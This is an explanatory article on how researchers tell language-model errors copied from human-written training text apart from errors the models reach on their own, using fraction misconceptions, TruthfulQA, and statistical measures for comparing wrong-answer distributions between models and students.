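# Telling copied human errors from a language model's own errors by comparing error distributions

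## What it means for a model to copy a human error

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text, most of it written by people, to predict what comes next in a passage. When a model answers questions, some of its errors are ones that people also make. For example, it may state that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis, which many people believe. Other errors resemble nothing that a person would write. Researchers who want to know where these errors come from can compare the model's wrong answers with the wrong answers people give to the same questions.

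The sum of 1/4 and 1/3 is 7/12. A common wrong answer is 2/7, which comes from adding the numerators and adding the denominators. In *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions*, Gabriel, Coché and colleagues (2013) tested 439 Belgian pupils and found that 62% of fourth-graders and 22% of sixth-graders made this kind of mistake when they added or subtracted fractions with different denominators.

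Suppose that a language model also answers 2/7. It could have produced this same answer in any of three ways. Its training text may have contained that exact sum with that answer. The text may instead have contained many pupils' sums with other numbers, from which the model learned to add the numerators and denominators separately. Or the model may have arrived at this shortcut without any example to copy.

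### How training on text can teach a falsehood

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a training document, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The average penalty over all the training text, called the cross-entropy loss, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is true. If the training text continued "1/4 + 1/3 =" with 2/7 three times in ten, the model with the lowest loss would give 2/7 a probability of about 0.3 at that point, and a model that ruled it out would have a higher loss. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) note in *AI Deception* that when human text contains false information, systems that learn to mimic the text tend to repeat the false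 claims.

A wrong answer with a probability of 0.3 would usually be less likely than the right one. But for some questions the falsehood is the more common continuation, and context can also make the wrong answer more likely than the right one, because false statements cluster. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports a count from news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event for whether it was true. Two mentions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were spread at random (0.0009 against 0.00044). A model can therefore lower its loss by detecting signs that the current document is unreliable. By the same reasoning, a prompt that looks like a struggling pupil's homework should make 2/7 more likely than a prompt that looks like a textbook would, though the news count does not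 test that.

### Imitative and non-imitative falsehoods

The standard terms for this problem come from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The paper calls a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the training distribution, so that the training objective rewards it. A non-imitative falsehood is one that the training objective does not reward. It may occur because the model learned the training distribution badly or because the question has odd syntax.

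TruthfulQA gives a multiplication as its example of bad learning. Asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's model GPT-3 answered 14812, about a tenth of the correct product, 152,643. GPT-3 had failed to generalise from the multiplications in its training text. It was not repeating a popular belief, because there is none about this product.

A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it should make fewer mistakes like the multiplication one and more imitative ones. Lin and colleagues found the second effect, which they call inverse scaling, in the models of the time. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the true but uninformative answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest gave the answer that you will have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

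This trend is consistent with imitation but does not establish it. Lin and colleagues had tried many of their questions on GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently got right, so the remaining questions might exploit some weakness of large models other than imitation. They tested control questions and paraphrases and concluded that the form of the questions did not explain most of the errors, but conceded that more "semantic" weaknesses are harder to rule out.

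The definition is also hard to apply because it depends on how likely an answer is under the training distribution, which an outsider who sees only the model's answers cannot look up. Researchers therefore have to infer from the model's behavior that an error is imitative, or search the training text.

Nor does a false answer need a false source. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a model that has learned from entirely error-free text. They imagine using its probabilities to sort statements into valid ones and errors, and they prove a lower bound on how often the model will generate an error:

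error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps it small. With several prompts, the middle term uses the largest number of valid answers for any prompt and the smallest number of errors for any prompt. If the model cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones, it must produce invalid ones.

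Birthdays are the clearest case, since no pattern links a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Other errors come from a poor fit between the model and the task. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. This may be partly because models receive such a word in chunks like D/EEP/SEE/K rather than letter by letter. Kalai and colleagues treat errors copied from the training text separately, as "garbage in, garbage out".

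The miscounted letters and GPT-3's multiplication are model-specific errors: wrong answers that come from the model's own limits or design rather than from human errors in its training text. An answer of 2/7 is harder to classify. A rule determines the sum of any two fractions, whereas no rule determines a person's birthday, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) finds no statistical reason why pretraining should lead to falsehoods about systematic facts such as arithmetic. So a model that answers 2/7 has either picked up a human error from its training text or failed to learn the correct rule well enough.

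### Errors that people and models reach separately

A model may have learned the right thing badly, in the same way that many ten-year-olds do. The division into imitative and non-imitative falsehoods has no separate category for this case.

The pupils themselves probably did not copy 2/7 from anywhere, because sums with unlike denominators were not yet on the fourth-grade programme when Gabriel and colleagues tested them. In *A Unified Model of Arithmetic with Whole Numbers, Fractions, and Decimals*, Braithwaite and Siegler describe two ways pupils may arrive at the mistake. They may carry over the procedure for multiplying fractions, where it is correct to handle numerators and denominators separately (1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12). Or they may treat each fraction as two independent whole numbers, adding the numerators together and the denominators together. The second explanation must account for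 some of the errors, because pupils often make the mistake before they have been taught to multiply fractions.

*Sharing a unit, measuring a length* (2026), an analysis of a fractions course, points out that adding numerators and denominators gives the right result in a ratio situation. For example, one hit in four throws and one hit in three throws make two hits in seven throws.

A model trained only on correct textbooks could still add fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators. Those textbooks multiply fractions by multiplying the numerators and multiplying the denominators, and the model could extend that pattern to addition.

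Braithwaite and Siegler's simulation of a child learning arithmetic gives this idea some support. They had the program practise problems from a textbook series for grades one to six, then compared its fraction answers with children's. The program produced the children's most common wrong answer on every test problem, and 72.2% of the children's wrong responses were among the answers it generated. But Braithwaite and Siegler wrote the faulty rules into the program themselves, by deleting parts of correct ones. The simulation shows that small departures from correct procedures can produce most of the children's errors. It doesn't show whether a learner would come up with those departures unaided, and a language model is a very different sort of learner.

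A convergent error is a wrong answer that people and a model reach independently because the task encourages it. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) raises this possibility. A content effect occurs when someone judges an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows. Models show such effects too, and the paper offers two explanations. Models may have copied the bad inferences that people wrote down, or people and models may have developed the same habit separately because it usually helps people reason about familiar situations and helps models predict text that is mostly believable. The paper does not decide between these explanations, but suggests altering the training objective and the training data to see which features produce the effect. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025)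 still described the mechanisms behind these effects as poorly understood.

Both explanations can hold at once. People converge on 2/7 and write it down, so it appears in training text, and a model that would have found the shortcut anyway is also trained on examples of it. The useful question is then whether the model would still make the error without those examples.

### Copying an answer and copying a habit

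An imitative error is a wrong answer that a model gives because its training text contains that error or the habit of reasoning behind it. A model may simply have memorised "1/4 + 1/3 = 2/7", in which case the error doesn't predict its answers to other sums. If it has instead learned to add the numerators and add the denominators, it will also answer 3/11 to 2/5 + 1/6, a sum it may never have seen and whose correct answer is 17/30.

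*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) provides some evidence on how models pick up wrong rules. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice in the main set of training texts, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the probability the model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one that his error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

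When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) preferred the correct solution in 59.0% of pairs. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, it preferred the correct solution in 48.8% of pairs, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Training had therefore given correct solutions no advantage over consistently false ones. The model's preference then depended on how frequent the false solutions were. When the false rule produced 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when it produced 80%, the model did so in 90%.

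Krestnikov also tested larger models, of 418 million to about 3 billion parameters, on problems that were not in their training text. The split between the correct solution and the false rule's solution stayed close to even, as one would expect from models that had learned both rules and could apply either to new numbers. Models that had learned neither rule might also split evenly, but models of the same sizes trained without a false rule put 96% or more on the correct solutions, so models of these sizes could learn the arithmetic.

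These are small models trained on artificial text, and one false rule, constructed differently, did somewhat worse against the truth. The contrast is still relevant to the fraction example, because adding numerators and denominators separately is a consistent rule that gives one wrong answer to each sum, while pupils' careless slips scatter over many answers. If Krestnikov's result carries over to ordinary training text, a model should pick up the misconception more readily than the slips.

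A model can also copy errors from text that another model wrote. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes using a strong model such as GPT-4 to generate training examples for weaker models. A weaker model can learn an error from those examples. The error is then imitative, because the training text contains it, even if no person has ever made it. So a mistake that people do not make may still have been copied, and two models may share a mistake because one learned from the other's output.

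### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows what to expect of a model's errors on fraction sums for each of these origins, assuming that people wrote any copied text.

| Origin of the error | Which wrong answer the model chooses | What happens under rewording | How common the error is in training text | Whether people err on the same item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative, a copied answer | The usual human one, 2/7 | The error goes when the numbers change | This sum appears often with the answer 2/7 | Yes |
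| Imitative, a copied habit | The usual human one, 2/7 | The error follows the numbers (3/11 for 2/5 + 1/6), but weakens when the question no longer looks like a school exercise | Sums with this mistake are common, and the model errs most where they are most common | Yes |
| Convergent | The usual human one, 2/7 | The error follows the numbers, and stays as long as the task still invites the shortcut | It may be common or rare, and the model errs either way | Yes |
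| Model-specific | Any wrong answer, and 2/7 only by chance | The error may change with details that do not matter to people, such as how the text splits into tokens | Rare or absent | No more than on other items |

The predictions in the first and last columns distinguish model-specific errors from the rest, but they don't distinguish copying from convergence, since both lead the model to give the same wrong answers as people on the same questions. Even thousands of matching errors on fraction tests would not help a researcher tell whether the model had copied them.

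The two middle columns can provide more evidence, though neither is decisive. Changing the numbers exposes a memorised answer but does little to distinguish a copied habit from a convergent shortcut. Rewording can distinguish them only if it removes the cues that accompany the habit in the training text while keeping the structure that leads to the mistake, and it is not always clear which is which. The frequency of the error in training text is informative mainly when it is low. If a model adds fractions by adding the numerators and the denominators, but its training text contains hardly any examples of this error, it has probably not copied them. If examples are common, the error could be either a copied habit or a convergent shortcut.

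Distinguishing copied errors from a model's own matters because the remedies differ. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to do little to reduce imitative errors, and expected more from training on an objective other than imitating web text. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, reduces common misconceptions. Developers can also clean the data, but deleting every instance of "1/4 + 1/3 = 2/7" would not remove the copied habit of adding numerators and denominators separately, because a model can learn it just as well from other sums. Krestnikov adds that a filter based on disagreement among sources would miss errors on which the sources agree.

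Cleaning the data would not remove a convergent error, because a model can arrive at one from correct text. The model has to get better at the task, as it does with model-specific errors. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled DEEPSEEK letter by letter and counted the single D correctly. For fractions, *Sharing a unit, measuring a length* suggests a check that a teacher could give to pupils, which is to see whether the supposed sum is smaller than one of its parts, as 2/7 is smaller than 1/3. A model that carried out this check would reject 2/7 even if it had originally copied that answer, so fixing the error this way would not reveal where it came from.

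## How to measure whether two sets of wrong answers match

A researcher who sees only a model's answers can still check whether it errs on the same questions as people and whether it gives the same wrong answers. A model may resemble people in one of these respects but not the other. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) compared two types of image classifier with people on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. A vision transformer, the newer type, was closer to people in which kinds of object it misclassified, while a convolutional network, the older type, was closer in what it mistook them for.

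### Errors on the same questions

To see whether errors fall on the same questions, researchers often use error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) adapted from a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Each answer counts only as right or wrong, and two solvers agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

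Two solvers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of questions (0.7² + 0.3²) if their errors were unrelated. If they agree on 79%, κ is 0.5.

Suppose two solvers are equally accurate, and one repeats the other's result with a certain probability and otherwise answers independently. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ then equals that probability. This is copying only in a statistical sense, because two solvers who made the same mistakes separately could have just as high a κ. *Beyond accuracy* gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that work differently but always produce the same output.

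κ is harder to interpret when one solver is much better than the other. If people get 60% of questions right and a model gets 95% right, κ cannot exceed 0.15, even if people err on every question the model misses. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing questions that people get right about half the time.

A model's overall accuracy does not determine whether it tends to miss the same questions as people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compares how people and models group shapes by eye. The image model SigLIP was more accurate than people, but the correlation between its results and people's accuracy on each item was only 0.53, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6.

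Error consistency doesn't depend on which wrong answer a solver gave. For 1/4 + 1/3, the answers 2/7 and 5/12 both count as wrong.

### Why the correct answers have to go

The wrong-answer distribution for a question is the share of its wrong answers that goes to each wrong answer. Correct answers are not counted. Suppose 100 students answer a multiple-choice question and 30 get it wrong. If 18 of them choose one of the wrong options, known as distractors, 9 choose another and 3 choose the last, the wrong-answer distribution is 60%, 30% and 10%.

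Including correct answers can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose students get a four-option question right 70% of the time. One model also gets it right 70% of the time, but 88% of its errors fall on the distractor that students choose least. Another model gets it right 95% of the time, and its errors are split among the distractors in exactly the same proportions as the students' errors. Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Measured over all four options, the distance from the students is 0.23 for the first model and 0.25 for the second, so the first seems closer even though the second matches the students' errors exactly.

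In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared 18 models with students on reading, history and economics questions, using all four answer options. Their baseline was a hypothetical solver that gives the correct answer the same probability on every question and splits the rest evenly among the distractors. Only a few very large models, on one set of reading questions, came significantly closer to the students than this solver. A solver can therefore do as well as most of these models without any information about which mistakes students make.

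### Measures for a single question

Suppose students' errors on a question split 60/30/10 across distractors X, Y and Z. A researcher asks two models the question repeatedly until each has given 50 wrong answers. Model A's errors split 30/14/6 and model B's split 4/2/44.

The simplest measure is the share of a model's errors that fall on X, the distractor students choose most often. This share is 60% for model A and 8% for model B. It does not show how the remaining errors divide between Y and Z.

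Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, use an alignment score that gives partial credit for the less popular distractors. For each error it is

alignment = (share of students who chose the model's distractor) ÷ (share who chose the most popular distractor)

An error on X scores 1, an error on Y scores 0.5 and an error on Z scores 0.17. The average is 0.76 for model A and 0.25 for model B. A score of 1 does not mean that a model's errors match the students', because a model that always chose X would score 1, while a model whose errors split exactly as the students' do would score 0.77.

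Liu and colleagues also correlate the model's probabilities for the distractors with the shares of students who chose them. If p is the students' share for a distractor, q is the model's, and p̄ and q̄ are the averages over the distractors, Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(p − p̄)(q − q̄) ÷ √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(q − q̄)²]

Model A's errors have a correlation of 0.997 with the students' errors, and model B's have a correlation of −0.78. But correlation doesn't measure how strong a preference is. A model whose errors split a nearly even 36/33/31 has a correlation of exactly 1 with the students' 60/30/10. High correlations also arise easily by chance with only three distractors, because a model that ranked them at random would match the students' order one time in six. A correlation for a single question therefore means very little, and only an average over many questions is worth reporting.

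Total variation distance compares the shares directly:

TV = ½ Σ|p − q|

For model A this is ½(0 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02, and for model B it is ½(0.52 + 0.26 + 0.78) = 0.78. This is the fraction of the model's errors that would have to move to another distractor to match the students' split, or 1 of 50 errors for model A and 39 of 50 for model B.

Jensen-Shannon divergence starts from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which becomes infinite if the model never chooses a distractor that some students chose. To avoid this, one compares both distributions with their midpoint, m = ½(p + q):

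JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1, and is 0.001 for model A and 0.50 for model B. Tuli and colleagues take its square root, which they call the Jensen-Shannon distance and which would be 0.71 for model B. Figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers take the square root or neither does.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared security experts' survey answers with models' predictions of those answers. Agreement looked high under Jensen-Shannon divergence, but was much lower for most models under a score based on chi-square distance. In its usual form, chi-square distance takes the squared difference between the model's and the humans' shares for each option and divides it by the humans' share, so it grows quickly when a model favours an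 option that few people choose.

Entropy describes how spread out a single distribution is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy, H, is 0 when all the errors fall on one distractor and highest when they split evenly among the distractors. The value 2^H is the effective number of wrong answers in use, which is 2.45 for the students. Equal entropy does not show that two sets of errors match, because a 10/30/60 split across the distractors has the same entropy as a 60/30/10 split.

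The table adds two imaginary solvers for comparison. One splits its errors evenly and the other always chooses X.

| Measure | Model A (30/14/6) | Model B (4/2/44) | Even split | Always X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share on the students' favourite | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Alignment score | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Correlation with students | 0.997 | −0.78 | undefined | 0.92 |
| Total variation distance | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
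| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Effective number of wrong answers (students: 2.45) | 2.50 | 1.56 | 3 | 1 |

### What chance would produce

A score means little unless we know what a solver with no knowledge of human errors would get. Liu and colleagues illustrate their alignment score with a question on which 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three distractors. A solver that picked distractors at random would score 1, 0.67 or 0.5 with equal probability, for an average of 0.72. A solver that picked them in the same proportions as the students would average 0.78. A score of 0.75 on this question is therefore about halfway between random guessing and perfect imitation.

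This chance baseline varies with the question (it is 0.56 for the 60/30/10 split), so a researcher has to compute it on the same questions the model got wrong. Some benchmarks build the baseline into the score. *SimBench* (2025) tests how well models predict the spread of human responses in 20 datasets. A model that split its predictions evenly over the options would score 0, and a perfect match would score 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the 45 models tested, scored 40.8. Ten models scored below 0, so their predictions were further from the human responses than an even split.

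The baseline is also hard to set when a researcher compares two individual solvers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that if both solvers are wrong on a four-option question and choose at random among the wrong options, they will agree a third of the time. But wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Two students who each drew an error independently from the 60/30/10 split would agree 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), and with a 90/5/5 split, more than 80% of the time.

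Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for this in a study of 38 models. Each model answered each question five times, so a pair of models gives up to 25 pairings per question. They take the pairings in which at least one model is wrong, and count the share in which both give the same wrong answer. The share expected by chance is

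expected = [pᵢpⱼ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)] × h

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two models' error rates. The fraction in brackets is the probability that both are wrong, given that at least one is. The last term, h, is the average probability that two wrong answers from the other 36 models match, which Tieman and Markou estimate question by question. If both models are wrong 40% of the time, the fraction is 0.25. The expected share is then 0.08 if h is a third and 0.115 if h is 0.46. Tieman and Markou then rescale the excess over chance as in κ.

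Adapting this correction to people requires choosing whose errors supply h. If h comes from other models, the corrected score measures whether this model resembles students more than models in general do. A misconception that every model had learned from its training text would then be part of the baseline, so the correction would remove it. A solver that picks distractors at random is a better baseline for testing whether models make human errors at all, but scoring above it doesn't show whether a model copied those errors or converged on them independently.

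### How closely people match each other

Even another group of students would not reproduce the 60/30/10 split exactly. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement one can expect from a model, and researchers estimate it by comparing one group of people with another. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a ceiling and a chance baseline for labels that people and models gave to debate texts. These are judgements rather than errors, but the comparison works the same way. The researchers split the human labels into two groups ten times, and the total variation distance between the groups averaged 0.45. The distance from the human labels was 0.75 for a randomised baseline, 0.57 for GPT-5, and 0.49 for a combination of models. A distance of 0.49 would look like a poor match without the human comparison, but it is about 87% of the way from the random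 baseline to the ceiling. GPT-5's distance is 60% of the way.

The human ceiling has to come from the same kind of comparison as the model's score. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, κ between two people averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across the 45 pairs, but each model was compared with the average of all ten people. An average is less noisy than any one person and, according to the paper, may be easier to match. A model could therefore score above 0.489 without matching the group better than a typical person does. A fairer ceiling would come from comparing each person with the average of the other nine.

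Having few human errors also lowers the ceiling. Liu and colleagues kept questions that at least 50 students had answered and that more than 5% had got wrong. A question that only just met both conditions would have three wrong responses, far too few to establish which distractor students choose most often. Most of the questions must have had more, since students got about 40% wrong on average.

### Permutation tests

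A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a distance at least as large as the observed one. For a single question, a researcher can pool the errors of, say, 100 students with 50 from a model, shuffle them, split them into new groups of 100 and 50, and measure the distance between the groups. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share that reach the observed distance. Most shuffles would produce a distance larger than model A's 0.02, and practically none would reach model B's 0.78, so model B's errors differ from the students' by more than chance would explain. Model A's errors may still come from a different distribution than the students', because the test can miss a small difference.

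A researcher with many questions and one answer to each can test the hypothesis that a model's choice of wrong answer is unrelated to anyone else's. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, did this for pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Ding shuffled the wrong answers among the questions, which preserves how often each model picks each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both erred on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%), compared with 31% after shuffling (p = 0.003). GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 both erred on only 12 questions and chose the same wrong option on 6 of them (50%), compared with 27% after shuffling (p = 0.07). With so few shared errors, even a match rate nearly twice the shuffled rate could be due to chance.

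Every shuffled answer in such a test should still be a possible error. If the shuffle moves a "B" to a question whose correct answer is B, no wrong answer can match it, and the chance level comes out too low.

### How concentrated the students' errors are

A match is more informative when students' errors concentrate on one wrong answer. If their errors split 34/33/33 across three wrong answers, a model that guesses at random among them will match the students almost perfectly. If the errors split 90/5/5, random guessing is 0.57 away in total variation distance, so a model that matches the students must favour their most common wrong answer for some reason other than chance.

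Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, propose a measure for sorting questions in this way. They calculate the effective number of distractors in use and divide it by the number available, D:

D′ = 2^H and D̄ = D′ ÷ D

D̄ is 1 when the errors split evenly and 1/D when they all fall on one distractor. Diener and colleagues tested it on answers to the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation from two groups of physics students in Botswana, 48 in one year and 206 in the next. This test is a concept inventory, a validated multiple-choice test whose distractors are built from known student misconceptions. Its 47 questions ranked similarly by D̄ in the two groups (rank correlation 0.78). D̄ was almost unrelated to how many students got a question right, so it measured something other than difficulty.

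On seven questions with low scores and low D̄ in both groups, about 80% of the wrong answers were ones that earlier research had linked to a specific misconception. In 13 of 14 comparisons, students with higher total scores were more likely to choose those answers when they erred. Diener and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the distractors merely attracted students who knew little.

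A high D̄ is harder to interpret, because one misconception may fit several distractors. On two neighbouring questions about a change in the direction of motion, about 80% of wrong answers matched the same misconception, but D̄ was near 0.67 on one and near 0.32 on the other. A low D̄ does not prove that there is a misconception, because an error in the answer key would also produce a low D̄. Such an error could make a model and students appear to share a mistake when both are right. Ding notes that a minority of the GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled. He mentions one whose listed answer is B, although all four models in his comparison answered D.

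A small sample tends to miss the rarer wrong answers, which makes errors look more concentrated than they are. Diener and colleagues' description of their method as independent of sample size therefore seems too strong. On all seven questions with low D̄, the value was lower in the group of 48 than in the group of 206, as one would expect from this bias. Diener and colleagues plan to add a correction for small classes.

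A cut-off for D̄ also does not carry over from one test to another. The seven questions had D̄ values of 0.40 or less and came from a test with four to eight distractors per question. With three distractors, even a 90/5/5 split has a D̄ of 0.49.

An older measure, which Bao and Redish developed for physics tests, uses squared shares instead of entropy:

Γ = (√Σp² − 1/√D) ÷ (1 − 1/√D)

Γ runs from 0 for an even split to 1 when all the errors fall on one distractor. Suppose 13 students' errors split 10/1/1/1 on one question, and ten students' errors split 5/5/0/0 on another. By Γ, the 10/1/1/1 split is more concentrated (0.56 against 0.41), because one answer dominates. By D̄, where lower values mean more concentration, the 5/5/0/0 split is more concentrated (0.50 against 0.55), because it uses fewer distractors. Diener and colleagues concede that Γ is more useful for finding questions that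 trigger one identifiable wrong answer. A match between a model and students is also most informative on those questions.

### Letters and scoring methods

Students and models may choose the same distractor because of its position among the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions and found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini chose "D" only about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was there, instead of the expected 25%. GPT-4.1's most frequent answer had the same text in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. A wrong answer that changes when the options are reordered is unlikely to be a copied misconception. Säuberli and colleagues account for position by asking each question four times, with every option appearing once in each position, and averaging the probabilities.

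Researchers also have to choose how to measure the model's preference among the options. In letter scoring, the prompt lists all the options, and the researcher compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. In full-text scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the researcher calculates the average log-probability per token of each option's wording. Letter scoring is closer to what students do, since they can compare the options, but it also picks up the model's bias toward particular letters. Full-text scoring avoids that bias, but an option may score well just because its wording is common.

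The two methods also produce different sets of errors. Liu and colleagues put 3,202 questions to Qwen-72B, which got 435 wrong under letter scoring and 1,323 wrong under full-text scoring. Its correlation with the students' choices of distractor was about half as high under full-text scoring. Part of any gap between the methods may arise because the model gets different questions wrong under each.

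### Few errors and repeated samples

A strong model makes few errors, so its wrong-answer distribution is uncertain. If a model drew 50 errors at random from exactly the students' 60/30/10 distribution, its total variation distance from them would average about 0.07. With five errors, the average would be 0.23, close to the 0.27 for an even split among the three wrong answers. Klein and colleagues recommend estimating this uncertainty with a bootstrap. The researcher randomly draws as many questions as the test contains, with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. For error consistency, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions.

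A strong model's errors also come from an unusual selection of questions, probably the hardest ones and those with mistakes in the answer key. Comparing its errors with a weaker model's is fair only on questions that both get wrong. Another option is to compare the probabilities that the models give to the distractors, even when they answer correctly, as Liu and colleagues do for their correlations.

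Asking one model the same question many times yields more wrong answers, but they can't replace answers from many people, because repeated samples show how unsure one model is, while the students' distribution shows how people differ from each other. In Ding's data, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a GPQA question were the same, although its most frequent answer was right only about half the time. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) found that the most common completion of an analogy made up 64% of human responses and 85% of models' responses.

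This concentration distorts the distance measures. A model that always gives the students' most common wrong answer has a total variation distance of 0.40 from the 60/30/10 split, so it looks less human than one that picks wrong answers at random. For such a model, it is better to take one answer per question and count how often it matches the students' most common wrong answer across many questions. Säuberli and colleagues instead flatten the model's probabilities by dividing the underlying scores by a temperature, which they choose to match the students as closely as possible. Because they chose the temperature using the same student data they tested the model on, they describe their results as an upper bound.

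Researchers can also ask a model to predict the whole distribution of people's answers. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), a study of opinion polls, found that this reproduced the spread of human answers fairly well, whereas asking the model to answer as single individuals produced far too little spread. But a model can predict students' mistakes without making them itself, so predicted distributions measure how well it predicts human errors, not where its own errors come from.

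Testing many models does not provide independent respondents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that two of Meta's models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both erred. One of the two was built on a language-only model related to the other. Agreement was also higher between models from the same developer. If twenty models choose the wrong answer that students choose most often, they may together provide little more evidence than one model would.

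## Evidence from tests that students have also taken

Many educational tests come with records of how many students chose each option, so a researcher can give a model the same questions and compare its wrong answers with the students'. In an early example from physics, Wheeler and Scherr observed in 2023 that ChatGPT's wrong answers often mirrored common student misconceptions, according to *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026). But the physics tests that researchers were using had been public for years, some for decades, so ChatGPT could have learned from text about those questions, including descriptions of students' mistakes.

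### 3,202 questions with student responses

Liu and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using 3,202 four-option questions from three assessment platforms. The questions covered mathematics, biology, physics, social sciences, reading comprehension and the humanities. They tested models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The table shows how many questions each model got wrong, and what percentage of those errors fell on the distractors that students chose most, second most and least often.

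| Model | Errors, letter scoring | Split of errors (%) | Alignment score | Errors, text scoring | Split of errors (%) | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 1,781 | 51.6 / 32.6 / 15.8 | 0.757 | 2,116 | 39.0 / 31.9 / 29.1 | 0.648 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1,309 | 54.2 / 31.3 / 14.5 | 0.775 | 1,886 | 41.5 / 32.2 / 26.2 | 0.673 |
| Qwen 3B | 1,078 | 55.9 / 28.8 / 15.2 | 0.784 | 1,758 | 41.9 / 32.3 / 25.9 | 0.670 |
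| Qwen 7B | 794 | 56.5 / 28.1 / 15.4 | 0.785 | 1,630 | 41.3 / 31.4 / 27.3 | 0.670 |
| Qwen 14B | 561 | 58.6 / 29.1 / 12.3 | 0.803 | 1,451 | 42.9 / 30.7 / 26.5 | 0.682 |
| Qwen 72B | 435 | 59.3 / 25.1 / 15.6 | 0.783 | 1,323 | 42.6 / 30.8 / 26.5 | 0.682 |
| Llama 1B | 1,887 | 49.2 / 33.1 / 17.7 | 0.731 | 2,079 | 38.7 / 32.2 / 29.1 | 0.647 |
| Llama 3B | 1,515 | 51.2 / 31.8 / 17.0 | 0.751 | 1,893 | 42.0 / 32.8 / 25.1 | 0.676 |
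| Llama 8B | 1,259 | 51.4 / 29.7 / 18.9 | 0.748 | 1,684 | 43.1 / 30.7 / 26.2 | 0.679 |
| Llama 70B | 747 | 54.2 / 30.5 / 15.3 | 0.778 | 1,352 | 43.7 / 29.8 / 26.5 | 0.687 |

Random guessing would put a third of the errors on each distractor. With letter scoring, where the model sees all the options, 49% to 59% of errors fell on the distractor students chose most often. With text scoring, where the model sees only the question, 39% to 44% did. With this many errors, even 39% is too far above a third to be due to chance.

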